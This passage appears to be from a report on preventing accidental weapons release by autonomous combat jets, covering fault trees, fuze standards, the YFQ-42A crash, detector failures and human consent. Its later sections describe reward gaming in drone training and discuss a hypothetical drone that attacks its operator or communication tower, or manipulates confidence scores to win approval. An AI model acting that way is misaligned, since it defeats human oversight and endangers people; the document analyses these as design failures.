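They search for such faults with a fault tree, a diagram that connects an accident to the faults that could cause it. An AND means that all the faults it joins must happen, and an OR means that any one of them is enough. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a talk by a US Army fuze engineer, gives the arithmetic for two faults with probabilities A and B. If the faults are independent, the chance that both happen is A × B, and the chance that at least one happens is A + B − A × B, which is close to A + B when both probabilities are small.

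The risk of accidental release is the sum of the risks from each release path, so adding locks to one path does not reduce the risk from another that bypasses them. Suppose the normal release path fails once in a billion flights and the jettison path once in a million. The aircraft will then drop something by accident about once in a million flights, however many locks designers add to the normal path. Because jettison may override the rack's interlock, designers should check early whether it is the weakest path.

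Redington reports that, under guidance from the Army's fuze safety board, analysts using this method set the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic at around 100 per cent. They assume that the program gives the dangerous output every time, then check whether the remaining barriers meet the limit without it. This understates the reliability of good software, but it saves them from estimating how often a complicated program will go wrong.

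Under the same assumption, a badly designed autonomous jet would lose most of its protection. If the mission software can set the master arm, switch the consent wire and send the firing signal, an analyst has to treat all three conditions as already met. That leaves only the rack's interlock and the fuze. If the same software also drives the interlock, only the fuze is left, and a diagram of the jet could show four safeguards in series even though the software can release all of them.

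Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, previewed a rule for fuzes that would also suit release circuits. Under the rule, designers must isolate the control of safety features from the munition's other functions. Where they can't, every component that helps to enable a safety feature, including software, counts as part of the fuze and must meet the fuze standard. A similar rule for aircraft would give builders a strong reason to keep the mission computer separate from the release locks, since otherwise they would have to show a safety board that the mission software met the standard for the locks.

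### The fuze's own safety features

If every lock on the aircraft fails, the fuze can still prevent an explosion. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and Redington notes that their warheads were prone to go off unintentionally. During the Second World War, designers began requiring fuzes to sense two independent conditions before arming.

The US standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each of which alone can prevent arming. The two must respond to different physical conditions. Velocity and acceleration do not count as different, because they are two measures of the same motion. At least one feature must depend on something that happens after the weapon starts to move, such as airflow past a falling bomb. Designers should also avoid relying on conditions that might occur in a truck or a storeroom.

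The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* allows no more than one failure in a million fuzes before someone intentionally starts the arming sequence. This limit applies from the factory onwards, including during storage, transport and loading. Between the start of the sequence and safe separation, the limit on premature arming loosens to one in 1,000. That interval is short, and at least one of the safety features may already have opened as designed.

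These figures are calculated, so they don't depend on observing a million fuzes to find one that armed. According to Redington, the main purpose of the calculation is to demonstrate that the design has no single-point failure, and the component failure rates come from handbooks, software tools and "conservative engineering judgment".

A fuze protects better against a bomb that falls off the aircraft than against a missile whose motor ignites by accident. The falling bomb meets the airflow but has received no signal of an intentional release, so a fuze that requires both stays safe. A missile ignited by stray current accelerates away from the aircraft, and a fuze that sensed only motion and distance would arm as designed. The standard lets designers count the launch action as one of the two conditions, but only if its signal irreversibly commits the weapon to launch. A missile's protection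 therefore depends partly on evidence from the aircraft that someone intended the launch.

Small armed drones make safe fuzes even harder to design. A small drone that takes off gently gives its fuze no launch jolt to sense, so designers lose one of the most useful arming conditions. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) reports that the 2017 revision of the standard is still current and that work on the next has begun. It also covers new guidelines for fuzes that operators control remotely, intended to let armed drones return safely with their warheads. Designers are also short of time, since a July 2025 memo from the US Secretary of War gives weapon boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones.

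### Why a release circuit can switch off

A flight computer and a release circuit need opposite responses to a fault. If the flight computer stops, the jet crashes, perhaps onto a town. Builders therefore fit several computers that vote, so the jet keeps flying if one fails. A release circuit can safely stop at any moment before the weapon begins to leave. If the power drops or a message fails its check, the circuit opens, the weapon stays on its rack and the jet flies home. A system's safe state is the condition it falls back to after a fault because that condition does the least harm, and for release it is usually "off".

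This makes accidental release much easier to prevent than unsafe flight. Designers only have to show that the release circuit stays open unless a short list of conditions holds, whereas they have to show that a flight computer keeps producing good outputs in situations they may not have foreseen. A few relays and a little logic are enough for the release circuit, and engineers can examine something that small completely. The circuit does not have to judge whether a target is hostile, and it can stay open whenever there is any kind of doubt.

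Flight control and weapons release should not share a computer. Quickly restarting a failed flight computer is a good way to keep the jet in the air, but the restart can briefly leave output wires in an undefined state. If one of those wires leads to a weapons rack, that may be long enough to trigger a release. The rocket on the USS Forrestal fired at a similar moment, while the aircraft was switching from one power supply to another.

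Switching off the release circuit is not always safe, however. After an irreversible commit to launch, it may leave a missile on the rail with its battery spent or its motor burning, and letting the missile go may be less dangerous. If a bomb is left hanging by one hook, the aircraft has to carry it back over the houses near the runway. A jet losing power may need to jettison its weapons over empty ground while it can, which a dead circuit would prevent.

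Fire and impact pose a different problem because they can destroy the parts that keep the circuit off. Designers of nuclear weapons have gone furthest in addressing this, by pairing strong links with weak links. A strong link is a rugged switch that keeps electrical energy away from the detonators and closes only when it receives a particular pattern of signals that stray current is very unlikely to imitate. A weak link is a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and it fails permanently under less heat than the strong link can withstand. In a fire, the weak link should fail first, so that by the time the strong link gives way, the weapon can no longer detonate in the normal way.

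### When the weapon has to work

A component that fails permanently in a fire might also fail on a hot day, leaving the weapon unusable when it is needed. The stated purpose of the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1822*, which sets design requirements for nuclear weapon systems, is therefore to ensure both operational capability and compliance with safety standards. Conventional weapons have the same problem, since a fighter's failure to fire at an incoming cruise missile may lead to as many deaths as an accidental firing.

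To see the size of the trade-off, suppose a designer has three independent channels, each of which wrongly signals release on one in 1,000 occasions and wrongly withholds that signal equally often. The designer can choose how many channels must agree before the weapon is released.

| Rule for release | Releases when nobody wants it | Fails to release when someone does |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
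| Any one of three | About 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Any two of three | About 3 in a million | About 3 in a million |
| All three | 1 in a billion | About 3 in 1,000 |

Requiring all three channels instead of one makes an accidental release a million times rarer and a failed shot about three times more common. That is a good trade-off for a missile, which can fail or miss for many other reasons. The trade-off gets worse as channels are added or become less reliable. With ten channels that each wrongly block one release in 100, almost one shot in ten would fail.

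People are also tempted to bypass a lock that gets in their way, so a lock is more likely to stay in use if it adds almost no delay and seldom blocks an intended release. Forrestal's crews saved time by connecting cables and pulling pins early, and an air force whose jets kept failing to fire would face similar pressure to relax the lock's conditions. The ship's captain was under the same kind of pressure over the old bombs that later exploded. According to Cox, he considered them an extreme hazard, but getting rid of them would have meant cancelling the day's mission, so he reluctantly accepted the risk.

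### What independence is worth

The table's figure of one in a billion depends on the three channels failing independently, and the same condition applies to any set of barriers. If three barriers each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the barriers have to work, all three fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 demands, or once in a billion. A fleet of 500 jets that each flew once a day and met one demand per flight would have an accidental release about once every 5,500 years.

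Now suppose that 1 per cent of each barrier's failures come from events that defeat all three at once, such as a lightning strike or a bad software update. Engineers call these common-cause failures. If p is the failure rate of one barrier and c is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance of losing all three is roughly:

c × p + ((1 − c) × p)³ = 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.00099³ ≈ 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, ten thousand times worse than before. The same fleet would now have an accidental release nearly twice a year.

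Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared events, so a fourth barrier with the same weakness would leave the total at about one in 100,000. Reducing the shared events from 1 per cent of failures to a tenth of 1 per cent would bring the total to about one in a million. To get back to around one in a billion, designers would have to ensure that no more than about one failure in a million had a shared cause, a fraction far too small for tests to confirm.

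For a similar reason, Redington warns that a fault tree which depends on probabilities below one in a trillion "misses the point of the analysis". In Redington's experience, safety-critical systems fail in ways nobody had foreseen, and most of these failures involve people. In one example, certified components failed because someone had marked them "pass".

Using different kinds of parts removes some shared causes of failure but not all. Janow distinguishes common-cause failure, in which one event such as heating disables several components, from common-mode failure, in which several components fail in the same way, possibly for different reasons. Two switches of the same make may both stick because of the same manufacturing flaw, which a designer can avoid by buying the second from another maker. A fire will destroy both switches whoever made them, so the designer also has to put them in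 different places.

The fuze standard applies this thinking to electronic fuzes that have no mechanical barrier between the detonator and the main explosive. According to Janow's preview, most such fuzes need at least three switches in the path of the firing energy. At least one must be static, meaning it closes and stays closed, and at least one must be dynamic, meaning it passes energy only while something keeps switching it on and off. A short circuit or a frozen program can hold a switch closed but is very unlikely to produce the pulses a dynamic switch needs. At least two separate logic devices must control the switches, so that an error in one does not operate them all.

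Release circuits on autonomous jets could use the same methods, but many shared causes of failure lie outside the circuit. One mission file may feed several checks, which is how a single wrong coordinate got through at Pocheon. One ground crew may also prepare every barrier on every jet. On Forrestal, the pin and the cable had no electrical fault in common, but they shared a launch schedule, which a fault tree listing only components would have missed. An uncrewed jet could catch that error with a sensor on each safety pin and a simple relay that blocks changes of power supply on the parking area while any pin is out. The relay would have to work without the mission computer to avoid adding another shared cause.

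## Wrong commands from flight software and learned components

Interlocks keep a weapon on its rack until a correctly formed release command arrives, but they can't stop one sent by mistake, because it passes every electrical check. Software on an autonomous aircraft can send such a command because of an incorrect value, a misread message or a pattern it learned from unsuitable training images.

### Errors in software that works

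The most familiar cause is a wrong input. At Pocheon, the lead jet's computer worked out a correct release point for the wrong coordinates.

Sensor data can also become outdated before the software uses it. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres a second, so a track that is four seconds old is a kilometre behind the aircraft. Tracking software corrects for this by projecting the track forward, which works only if the time stamp is right and the aircraft has not turned.

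A subtler delay affects cameras. The detection software needs a moment to find the target in each picture, and the aircraft then interprets that slightly old detection using its present orientation. If the aircraft has turned in the meantime, the target seems to have moved. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) includes this delay in its simulation of a small aircraft that chases other drones. One simulated flight had a delay of 0.06 seconds. In a turn of 60 degrees a second, that delay puts the target's apparent direction off by 3.6 degrees, or about nine metres at a distance of 150 metres.

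Other wrong releases result from missing requirements. Suppose an operator authorises an attack on track 17. The jet loses the track, and four minutes later the tracking software reassigns the number to a new object, an air ambulance. Unless someone specified that permission lapses when a track is lost, the jet still has permission to attack track 17. Tests based on the written requirements would all pass, since none covers this case.

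Interfaces between modules are a particular worry for CCAs because different companies write the software. General Atomics is responsible for the YFQ-42A's autopilot, while another supplier provides the mission autonomy that directs it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). Both modules must use the same units, measure height from the same reference (sea level or the ground), and represent missing data the same way. For example, one module might send a target's position as distances north and east of the jet, and send two zeros when it has lost the target. If the next module reads the zeros as a position, it will place the target directly beneath the jet.

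Each supplier could test its module against its own documents and find nothing wrong. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises builders to partition safety-significant software physically and functionally. Partitioning stops a crash in one module from corrupting its neighbour, but it doesn't stop two modules from interpreting a message between them differently. Only the company that puts the modules together is well placed to find that mismatch.

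### Practice mode and live mode

The same guide distinguishes a system's state, such as "weapons armed", from its mode, such as maintenance, training or a mission. Whether a state is safe depends on the mode. Armed weapons are acceptable when a jet is engaging a target but not while crews are moving it around a base. Designers should look for dangerous combinations of modes and make them impossible. The system should also start up in the intended state every time.

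For weapon release, the most dangerous confusion is between practice and the real thing. Both the target and the weapon can be real or simulated, which gives four combinations:

| Target | Weapon | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | Early tests of air combat software |
| Simulated | Real | The American CCA live shots of 2026 |
| Real | Simulated | Practice attacks on crewed aircraft |
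| Real | Real | Combat, and shots at target drones |

The situations in the third and fourth rows differ by one wrong setting. The Phantom crew of 1982 believed they were in the third when they destroyed a friendly Jaguar.

Software makes it harder to avoid firing a live missile in practice, because mission software should behave the same way in practice as in combat, or practice would reveal little about combat. It therefore sends the same release command in both, and something later in the system has to turn that command into a simulated shot. If this depends on a value in memory, a restart or a missed update could leave that value wrong. A jet that carries no live missile on practice flights cannot fire one, whatever the setting. Where an air force needs jets on alert to train as well, the next best protection is a physical break in the firing circuit.

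A risk specific to the second row is that a digital target from an exercise could reach the network of a jet on a real mission. The jet could then fire a missile at empty sky, and the missile would fall on whatever was below.

### The YFQ-42A crash of 6 April 2026

At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. In its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, the company announced a pause in flight tests and declined to speculate about the cause. Ground testing continued while the company and the Air Force jointly investigated the crash.

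General Atomics gave its finding on 21 May. Its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". No weapons release was involved. Engineers had changed the software, technical authorities had endorsed the changes, and the type was flying again. Most accounts date the return to 21 May, but a spokesman told Defense One (2026) that flights had resumed on Wednesday, 20 May.

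David Alexander, president of the General Atomics division that builds the jet, later gave more detail in an interview reported in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). The company's standard autopilot had logged close to 700,000 flights and 9.3 million flight hours, but on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. For the CCA, engineers designed what Alexander called "more of a fighter autopilot", which allows tight turns without overstressing the airframe. By the time of the interview, the new autopilot had made about 43 flights.

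Trimble describes the new software as a non-linear inversion autopilot. Such an autopilot contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and runs it backwards: it starts from the motion it wants and calculates the forces and control movements that should produce it. In the simplest case, it multiplies the acceleration it wants by the mass it assumes. The aircraft's actual response is then:

actual acceleration = wanted acceleration × (assumed mass ÷ true mass)

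If the software assumes the jet is 20 per cent heavier than it is, every manoeuvre is 20 per cent stronger than intended, including those it has just limited to protect the airframe. An error in the centre of gravity is often worse, because the control surfaces turn the aircraft about that point, and the aircraft becomes unstable if it lies too far back.

"Miscalculation" could mean that the formula was wrong, that someone loaded a wrong fuel figure before takeoff, or that the software estimated the weight incorrectly in flight. The first would be a coding fault, and the second a correct program with a bad input. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a learned component was involved. The published descriptions fit ordinary engineering equations, which is one reason engineers could find and fix the fault within about six weeks.

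Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said in an Air Force statement quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine that the CCA programme "is set up to learn", even by "failing forward". The service argued that it is better to accept risk in testing than in operations. That is a fair argument about a crash in the desert that hurt nobody, but it gets weaker as the jets move to ordinary bases, because their software will keep changing there too. Alexander explained the pace by saying that "the customer says move quick".

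### When a missile leaves the aircraft

The crash is relevant to weapons because releasing one changes the aircraft's mass and centre of gravity, the two quantities that the autopilot got wrong. If a 4,000-kilogram jet carries a 150-kilogram missile under each wing, two metres from the centreline, firing one makes the jet almost 4 per cent lighter and moves its centre of gravity about eight centimetres towards the remaining missile. A well-designed autopilot should cope with a change of that size. But with four stations, each full or empty, engineers have to get 16 loadings right even before they account for fuel.

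The autopilot also has to switch to the new numbers at the right time. The signal to switch presumably comes from the stores management system, which may treat a weapon as gone because its connector has come out. LTV's engineers warned in 1987 that a weapon can stay on its hooks with its connector out. The flight software would then calculate as if the missile were gone while it was still hanging from one side, and this could happen with both modules working as built.

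An error of this kind could cause a weapons accident in several ways. The jet could crash on a town with its remaining missiles aboard, and a fire could set them off even if every fuze stayed safe. It could release a second weapon at the wrong angle or speed. If the jet was designed to jettison its stores automatically when it lost control, a wrong weight could lead directly to a release command over whatever was below.

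Rogoway recounts that the same type has since fired a missile from its internal bay with no reported trouble, after flights with inert missiles to check its handling. This is somewhat reassuring, but the YFQ-42A can also carry weapons under its wings, and a single shot from the bay is little evidence about launches from there. A missile under a wing sits farther from the centreline, so its departure unbalances the jet more.

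The 700,000 flights were evidence about one autopilot on one family of slow aircraft. Almost none of that evidence applied to the new autopilot the company wrote for a jet that flies differently. More generally, a builder can truthfully advertise millions of flight hours for an aircraft whose critical software is a few weeks old.

A learned controller might be able to adjust to a changed load without anyone writing the equations. Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 31.5-gram four-rotor drone in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three controllers in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that score well. The first trained in ideal conditions. The second trained while random forces pushed the simulated drone, which is the usual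 way to make a controller robust. The third used a second network to estimate the forces acting on the drone from its recent motion and motor signals. The researchers then attached weights to the real drone and measured its root-mean-square distance from its hovering point.

| Added weight | Trained in ideal conditions | Trained with random forces | Estimates the forces in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
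| None | 7.4 cm | 11.1 cm | 2.4 cm |
| 7.5% | 8.9 cm | Not flown | 2.8 cm |
| 15% | 10.1 cm | Not flown | 2.9 cm |
| 25% | 16.0 cm | Not flown | 3.0 cm |

The first controller behaved much like an autopilot set to the wrong weight. It gave too little thrust, so the drone sagged, and its error more than doubled at the heaviest load. The second controller, trained for rough conditions, made the real drone shake so badly, even with no added weight, that the team judged it unsafe to load. It had learned to respond as if violent disturbances were constant, and it overreacted to sensor noise.

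The third controller did very well, even though its estimates of the added weight were off by 3 to 7 per cent. But in a further test with a swinging load, its estimates were inaccurate during takeoff and at the start of the manoeuvre, and took a short time to settle. The experimenters attached every weight before the flight, and none dropped off in mid-air. This design would be weakest during an abrupt change in flight such as a weapon release, which the experiment did not test.

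### Scenes the software has never met

Engineers can read the equations of an autopilot and correct the wrong one, but they can't correct a learned component this way because its behaviour is spread over thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Learned components also have different typical faults, the most basic being that they may perform badly on inputs unlike their training data. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that drones are especially exposed to it because conditions in the air differ so much from those in the training images.

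Software that finds vehicles in aerial pictures gets worse when used in a new region with different roads, buildings, vehicles or light. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much worse. The researchers, from universities and the US Army Research Laboratory, used generative AI to make artificial labelled pictures for extra training, and prepared new sets of real aerial pictures from New Zealand and Utah. Their method improved average precision, a standard score that combines missed vehicles and false alarms, by 4 to 23 per cent over detectors trained only on the original region, so those detectors had lost at least that much in the new regions. Because the range is so wide, a good result in one new region is a poor guide to results in another.

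Some conditions are missing from both the training and the tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reviews the main video datasets used to test drone-detection software and finds that they consist of clear-weather recordings, even those made at night. A high score on these datasets therefore doesn't show how well the software works in fog.

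False recognition is the form of this error that could most directly kill someone on the ground. Detectors can mistake rubbish bins and air-conditioning units for vehicles when viewed from the air, according to *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026). Newer networks do this less often, but cluttered backgrounds remain a significant difficulty, and cities are among the most cluttered.

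A vehicle detector can also be accurate without distinguishing civilian vehicles from military ones, a distinction that matters for a weapon. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available detectors, some of them given extra training on civilian drone footage, on new military pictures. To make the comparison possible, the researchers merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class, so a detector that labelled every bus and tank a vehicle would get full marks. This was sensible for their purpose, but a buyer who saw only the score might take it as evidence that the software can tell buses from tanks.

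### Misplaced confidence

A detector normally gives each object a confidence score, and a designer may allow an attack only when the score is above some threshold. The threshold is meaningful if the detector is calibrated, meaning that objects scored 0.8 are what it reports about 80 per cent of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors perform outside their training conditions, warns that they are often poorly calibrated there. They may give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones, and the error can differ between kinds of object and between regions.

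*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) measured the effect on images of digits. The researchers calibrated a network on two collections and tested it on a third. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was 1.5 percentage points on familiar images and 16.2 on the unfamiliar collection. Digits are very different from aerial pictures, so the result shows only that a well-calibrated network can lose its calibration on unfamiliar images, even if nobody changes the network.

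In the earlier example, a jet may fire at any track scoring above 0.95. If the component is overconfident by the same 16 points, a score of 0.95 means a 79 per cent chance of being right, so the component is wrong about 21 out of 100 objects with that score instead of 5.

A classifier's confidence score can mislead even when every object looks exactly as it did in training, because hostile tracks may be rarer than they were in the training data. Suppose half the training tracks were hostile and a score of 0.95 was perfectly calibrated on that mixture, so that a track with that score had 19 to 1 odds of being hostile. If the jet then flies where only one track in 100 is hostile, the starting odds fall from even to 1 to 99, and the same evidence gives odds of only 19 to 99. About five out of six tracks that score 0.95 there are innocent. Airspace over a town is full of civilian traffic, so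 this error is largest where a mistake would do the most harm, and the operator cannot detect it from the threshold.

Raising the threshold helps only as far as the scores still rank objects correctly. An operator who sees "97 per cent" next to a track needs to know which mixture of objects and which conditions the number applies to, and the percentage alone does not show this.

### Rewards that miss the point

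Software trained by reinforcement learns to maximize the reward its designers specified, which rarely matches exactly what they wanted. The Department of Defense's guide lists the extreme case, "perverse instantiation", in which an autonomous system causes unintended harm in order to complete its mission.

Milder cases are routine, and van Hamersveld and colleagues describe several. They trained their drone's software with rewards for reaching its target, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and with penalties for rough handling. In all of the more than 120 trained versions, the software immediately went to full throttle. It slowed down after losing sight of the target only when the team cut the reward for speed and raised the reward for keeping the target in view. Earlier versions also continuously moved the elevator up to its limits. A stricter penalty on the wing's angle to the airflow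 stopped this, but the version that flew oscillated the rudder instead.

The designers predicted that a drone rewarded for being near its target could earn more points by circling than by arriving, so they made the final bonus shrink with time. Each of these corrections depended on somebody noticing or predicting the behaviour. Full throttle is easy to see on a graph, but a weapons reward that slightly favoured early shots over well-identified ones would be much harder to spot, because most early shots in a simulator would hit valid targets.

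### From the simulator to the X-62A

The drone's detector also performed worse in flight than the team had expected, especially from behind and against a cluttered background. The researchers therefore replaced the real target with a computed one, first at rest and then moving, before returning to a real aircraft. The drone eventually intercepted real manoeuvring targets, but its learned controller worked in real flight more readily than the perception system that supplied its input.

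Small timing errors in simulation also matter. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) reports that many simulators assume motors respond immediately, while measurements on very small drones show a lag of about 0.15 seconds, much longer than the interval between control commands. The paper calls the gap between simulation and reality "a primary cause of failure" for learned controllers.

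Learned software first flew a full-size fighter in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Four developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The aircraft fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and a safety pilot sat ready to take over. The programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

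By September 2023 the jet had made 21 flights and was practising dogfights against a crewed F-16. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour and that the safety pilots never had to step in during these dogfights. The testers also checked whether the software obeyed rules relevant to weapons, such as staying within engagement zones and having a clear avenue of fire.

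These flights showed that learned software could fly hard manoeuvres close to another aircraft without an accident. They are weaker evidence about weapons, because the releases in the programme's first flights were simulated. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights tested a series of different versions, and the last version had flown on far fewer than 21 of them.

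In April 2026 the X-62A intercepted a T-38 trainer 27 times over eight flights, steering by a live infrared sensor instead of simulated data, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes it as an operational sensor. These flights were a more realistic test than those of 2022 because perception errors could now cause steering errors. A companion programme tested safety rules and extra computing hardware meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within its operator's limits.

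In July, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The programme's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far anyone can trust it in the confusion of war.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known account of a learned system attacking its own side describes an event that never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit about a simulated drone whose task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human having the final say. According to PolitiFact's summary of the talk, the software had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so it attacked the human when the human refused permission.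 After it was trained not to do that, it attacked the communication tower used to send the refusals.

On 2 June the society added a correction saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the drone came from a "thought experiment" that originated outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes Hamilton as saying, "We've never run that experiment." The story is not evidence of how any drone behaves, but its premises can still be examined one by one.

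Designers could plausibly give points for destroyed missile sites and forget how an operator's refusal affects the score. If only destroyed sites count, every refusal means fewer points. The second round of training is the most realistic part of the story. In Hamilton's version, which Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* quotes, the trainers subtracted points for killing the operator but left the rest of the scoring alone. The software could still score higher by blocking refusals, so it found another way to block them. Giving points only for attacks that the operator had approved would have removed that incentive.

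The next premise, that the drone would learn to attack its operator or the tower, requires more assumptions. Software that learns by trial and error can only discover moves that its simulator allows. The simulator would have to let missiles destroy the operator and the tower, and would have to stop the refusals afterwards. Builders of a simulator for hunting missile sites have little reason to add either feature. A system that planned from broad general knowledge, however, could work out the connection without practising it. The drone would also have to carry the new behaviour into flight, but under the Department of Defense's guide, newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it.

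In the story, the software can attack the operator only because it controls weapons release. A human supposedly had to approve each attack, but no one approved that one, so the approval can only have been a message that the software could ignore. If the firing circuit physically required a signal from the operator, the same software with the same bad incentives could still command the attack, but the missile would stay on the aircraft.

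Destroying the tower helps the drone only if a further design error lets it fire when no refusal arrives. If weapons release requires explicit approval, destroying the tower prevents that approval from arriving, and the drone's score stops rising.

A less dramatic version of this scenario is possible despite both objections. Software that cannot release weapons still controls where the jet flies and what the operator sees. If training rewarded approved attacks, it would reinforce any behaviour that made approval more likely, including inflating confidence scores and leaving out details that would raise doubts. The operator would then willingly approve a bad shot, and the consent signal would be genuine.

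## What human consent to release can and cannot prevent

An operator can consent to a weapons release that should not happen. How well consent protects people on the ground depends on what the operator agreed to, what they knew at the time, and whether the aircraft can fire without them. The US Air Force has made public promises about human control of collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), but their wording leaves much unspecified.

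### The Air Force's two statements

When the U.S. Air Force announced the July 2026 missile test, it promised that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". General White said in the same announcement that the aircraft can carry out the employment sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if a person decides to fire and software then carries out the steps.

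The first statement does not define what counts as a decision. A pilot who approves one missile against one aircraft has decided to release a weapon, and so has a pilot who marks out a block of airspace and lets the jet attack any hostile drone it finds there for the next 20 minutes. The second statement does not specify how narrow the parameters are, whether the pilot sets them in flight or before takeoff, or what stops the jet if it strays outside them.

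The promise was weaker in February. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026) states that a human "retains authority over weapons release decisions" throughout development and testing. That promise does not extend to combat, and a commander can have authority over a shot but learn of it only afterwards. The July wording is firmer on both points because it gives the decision itself to the operator and sets no end date.

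In practice there is pressure towards broad approvals. CCAs respond to "intent-based commands" so that one operator can manage several aircraft, according to Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*. The US Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide allows broad approvals, although it recommends direct human control of release. Under the guide, a weapon should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a "control entity" (which can be software) applying criteria that the operator set or verified beforehand. In one of the guide's examples, launching the aircraft itself counts as authorisation to fire.

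### How much one approval covers

An operator can consent to a single shot, a set of targets, or an area for a period. For a single shot, the operator looks at one track and approves one weapon shortly before release. For a set of targets, the operator approves a list, and the software decides when and in what order to attack them. For an area, the operator approves a type of target within certain limits, and the software finds the targets.

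The table shows which accidents each could stop, assuming that something enforces the limits of the approval.

| Kind of accident | Consent to one shot | Consent to a set of targets | Consent to an area for a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommanded release | Stops some stray current, if consent closes a circuit | The same, but the circuit may stay closed for minutes | Very little, since the circuit may stay closed throughout |
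| Command given in error | Stops software errors at other times, but not the operator's own slip | Stops shots at anything off the list | Stops shots outside the area or period |
| Misdirected release | Stops it if the operator can check the location separately | Stops only errors visible when the operator approved the list | Stops almost none |
| Intended shot at a mistaken target | Stops it if the operator has separate evidence of identity | Stops only errors visible when the operator approved the list | Stops none, since the operator may never see the target |
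| Weapon failure after an intended release | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Narrow consent is better only if the operator has information to check the shot against. At Pocheon, troops on the ground approved one specific attack, but they relied on the lead pilot's mistaken report. Broad consent, such as permission to attack drones over a closed and empty stretch of sea, may put fewer people at risk than a rushed approval of one shot over a city.

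### Circuits and messages

A remote operator's consent always starts as a radio message, and how well it prevents accidental release depends on what receives that message. If a small, separate receiver decodes the message and closes a relay in the firing circuit, the mission software cannot fire without consent. If the mission software instead stores "approved" in memory and checks it before firing, a bug that skips the check or reads the entry for a different track can fire a missile that nobody approved.

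The relay also has a weakness, since it does not distinguish between targets. If the pilot approves a shot at one drone and the software fires at another, the current still flows. A message can specify the track, the weapon and a time limit, but something has to check the firing command against it. Builders could combine the two with a small, separate program that closes the relay only if the firing command matches the operator's message. This would block a shot at the wrong track number, but not a shot at a track that was wrong from the start.

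The US Department of Defense's guide similarly recommends that firing require at least two independent messages in the right order, one to arm and one to fire, each resulting from a separate action. The guide adds that "both messages should not originate within" the launching aircraft. This could mean that neither message may come from the aircraft, or only that at least one must come from elsewhere. On the looser reading, an operator could arm a missile at the start of a patrol and leave the software to send the command to fire.

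### When an approval goes stale

Suppose a jet is flying at 250 metres a second over empty desert when its pilot approves a missile shot at a hostile drone. The drone is out of range, so the software stores the approval and the jet follows the drone. Ten seconds later the radio link drops. Three minutes after the approval, the jet has flown 45 kilometres, and the drone has turned towards a town and is now within range. The software still has the stored approval, so it fires the missile.

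Consent from an authorised person to attack the right target may not prevent harm if conditions change after approval. A pilot may approve shooting down an aircraft over desert, but if it has moved by the time it is hit, the wreckage can land on houses. People on the ground can also move into danger. If a jet is circling to bomb a parked missile launcher, a bus may stop beside the launcher after the pilot has approved the attack. If the communications link is down, the pilot can't see the bus or call off the bomb.

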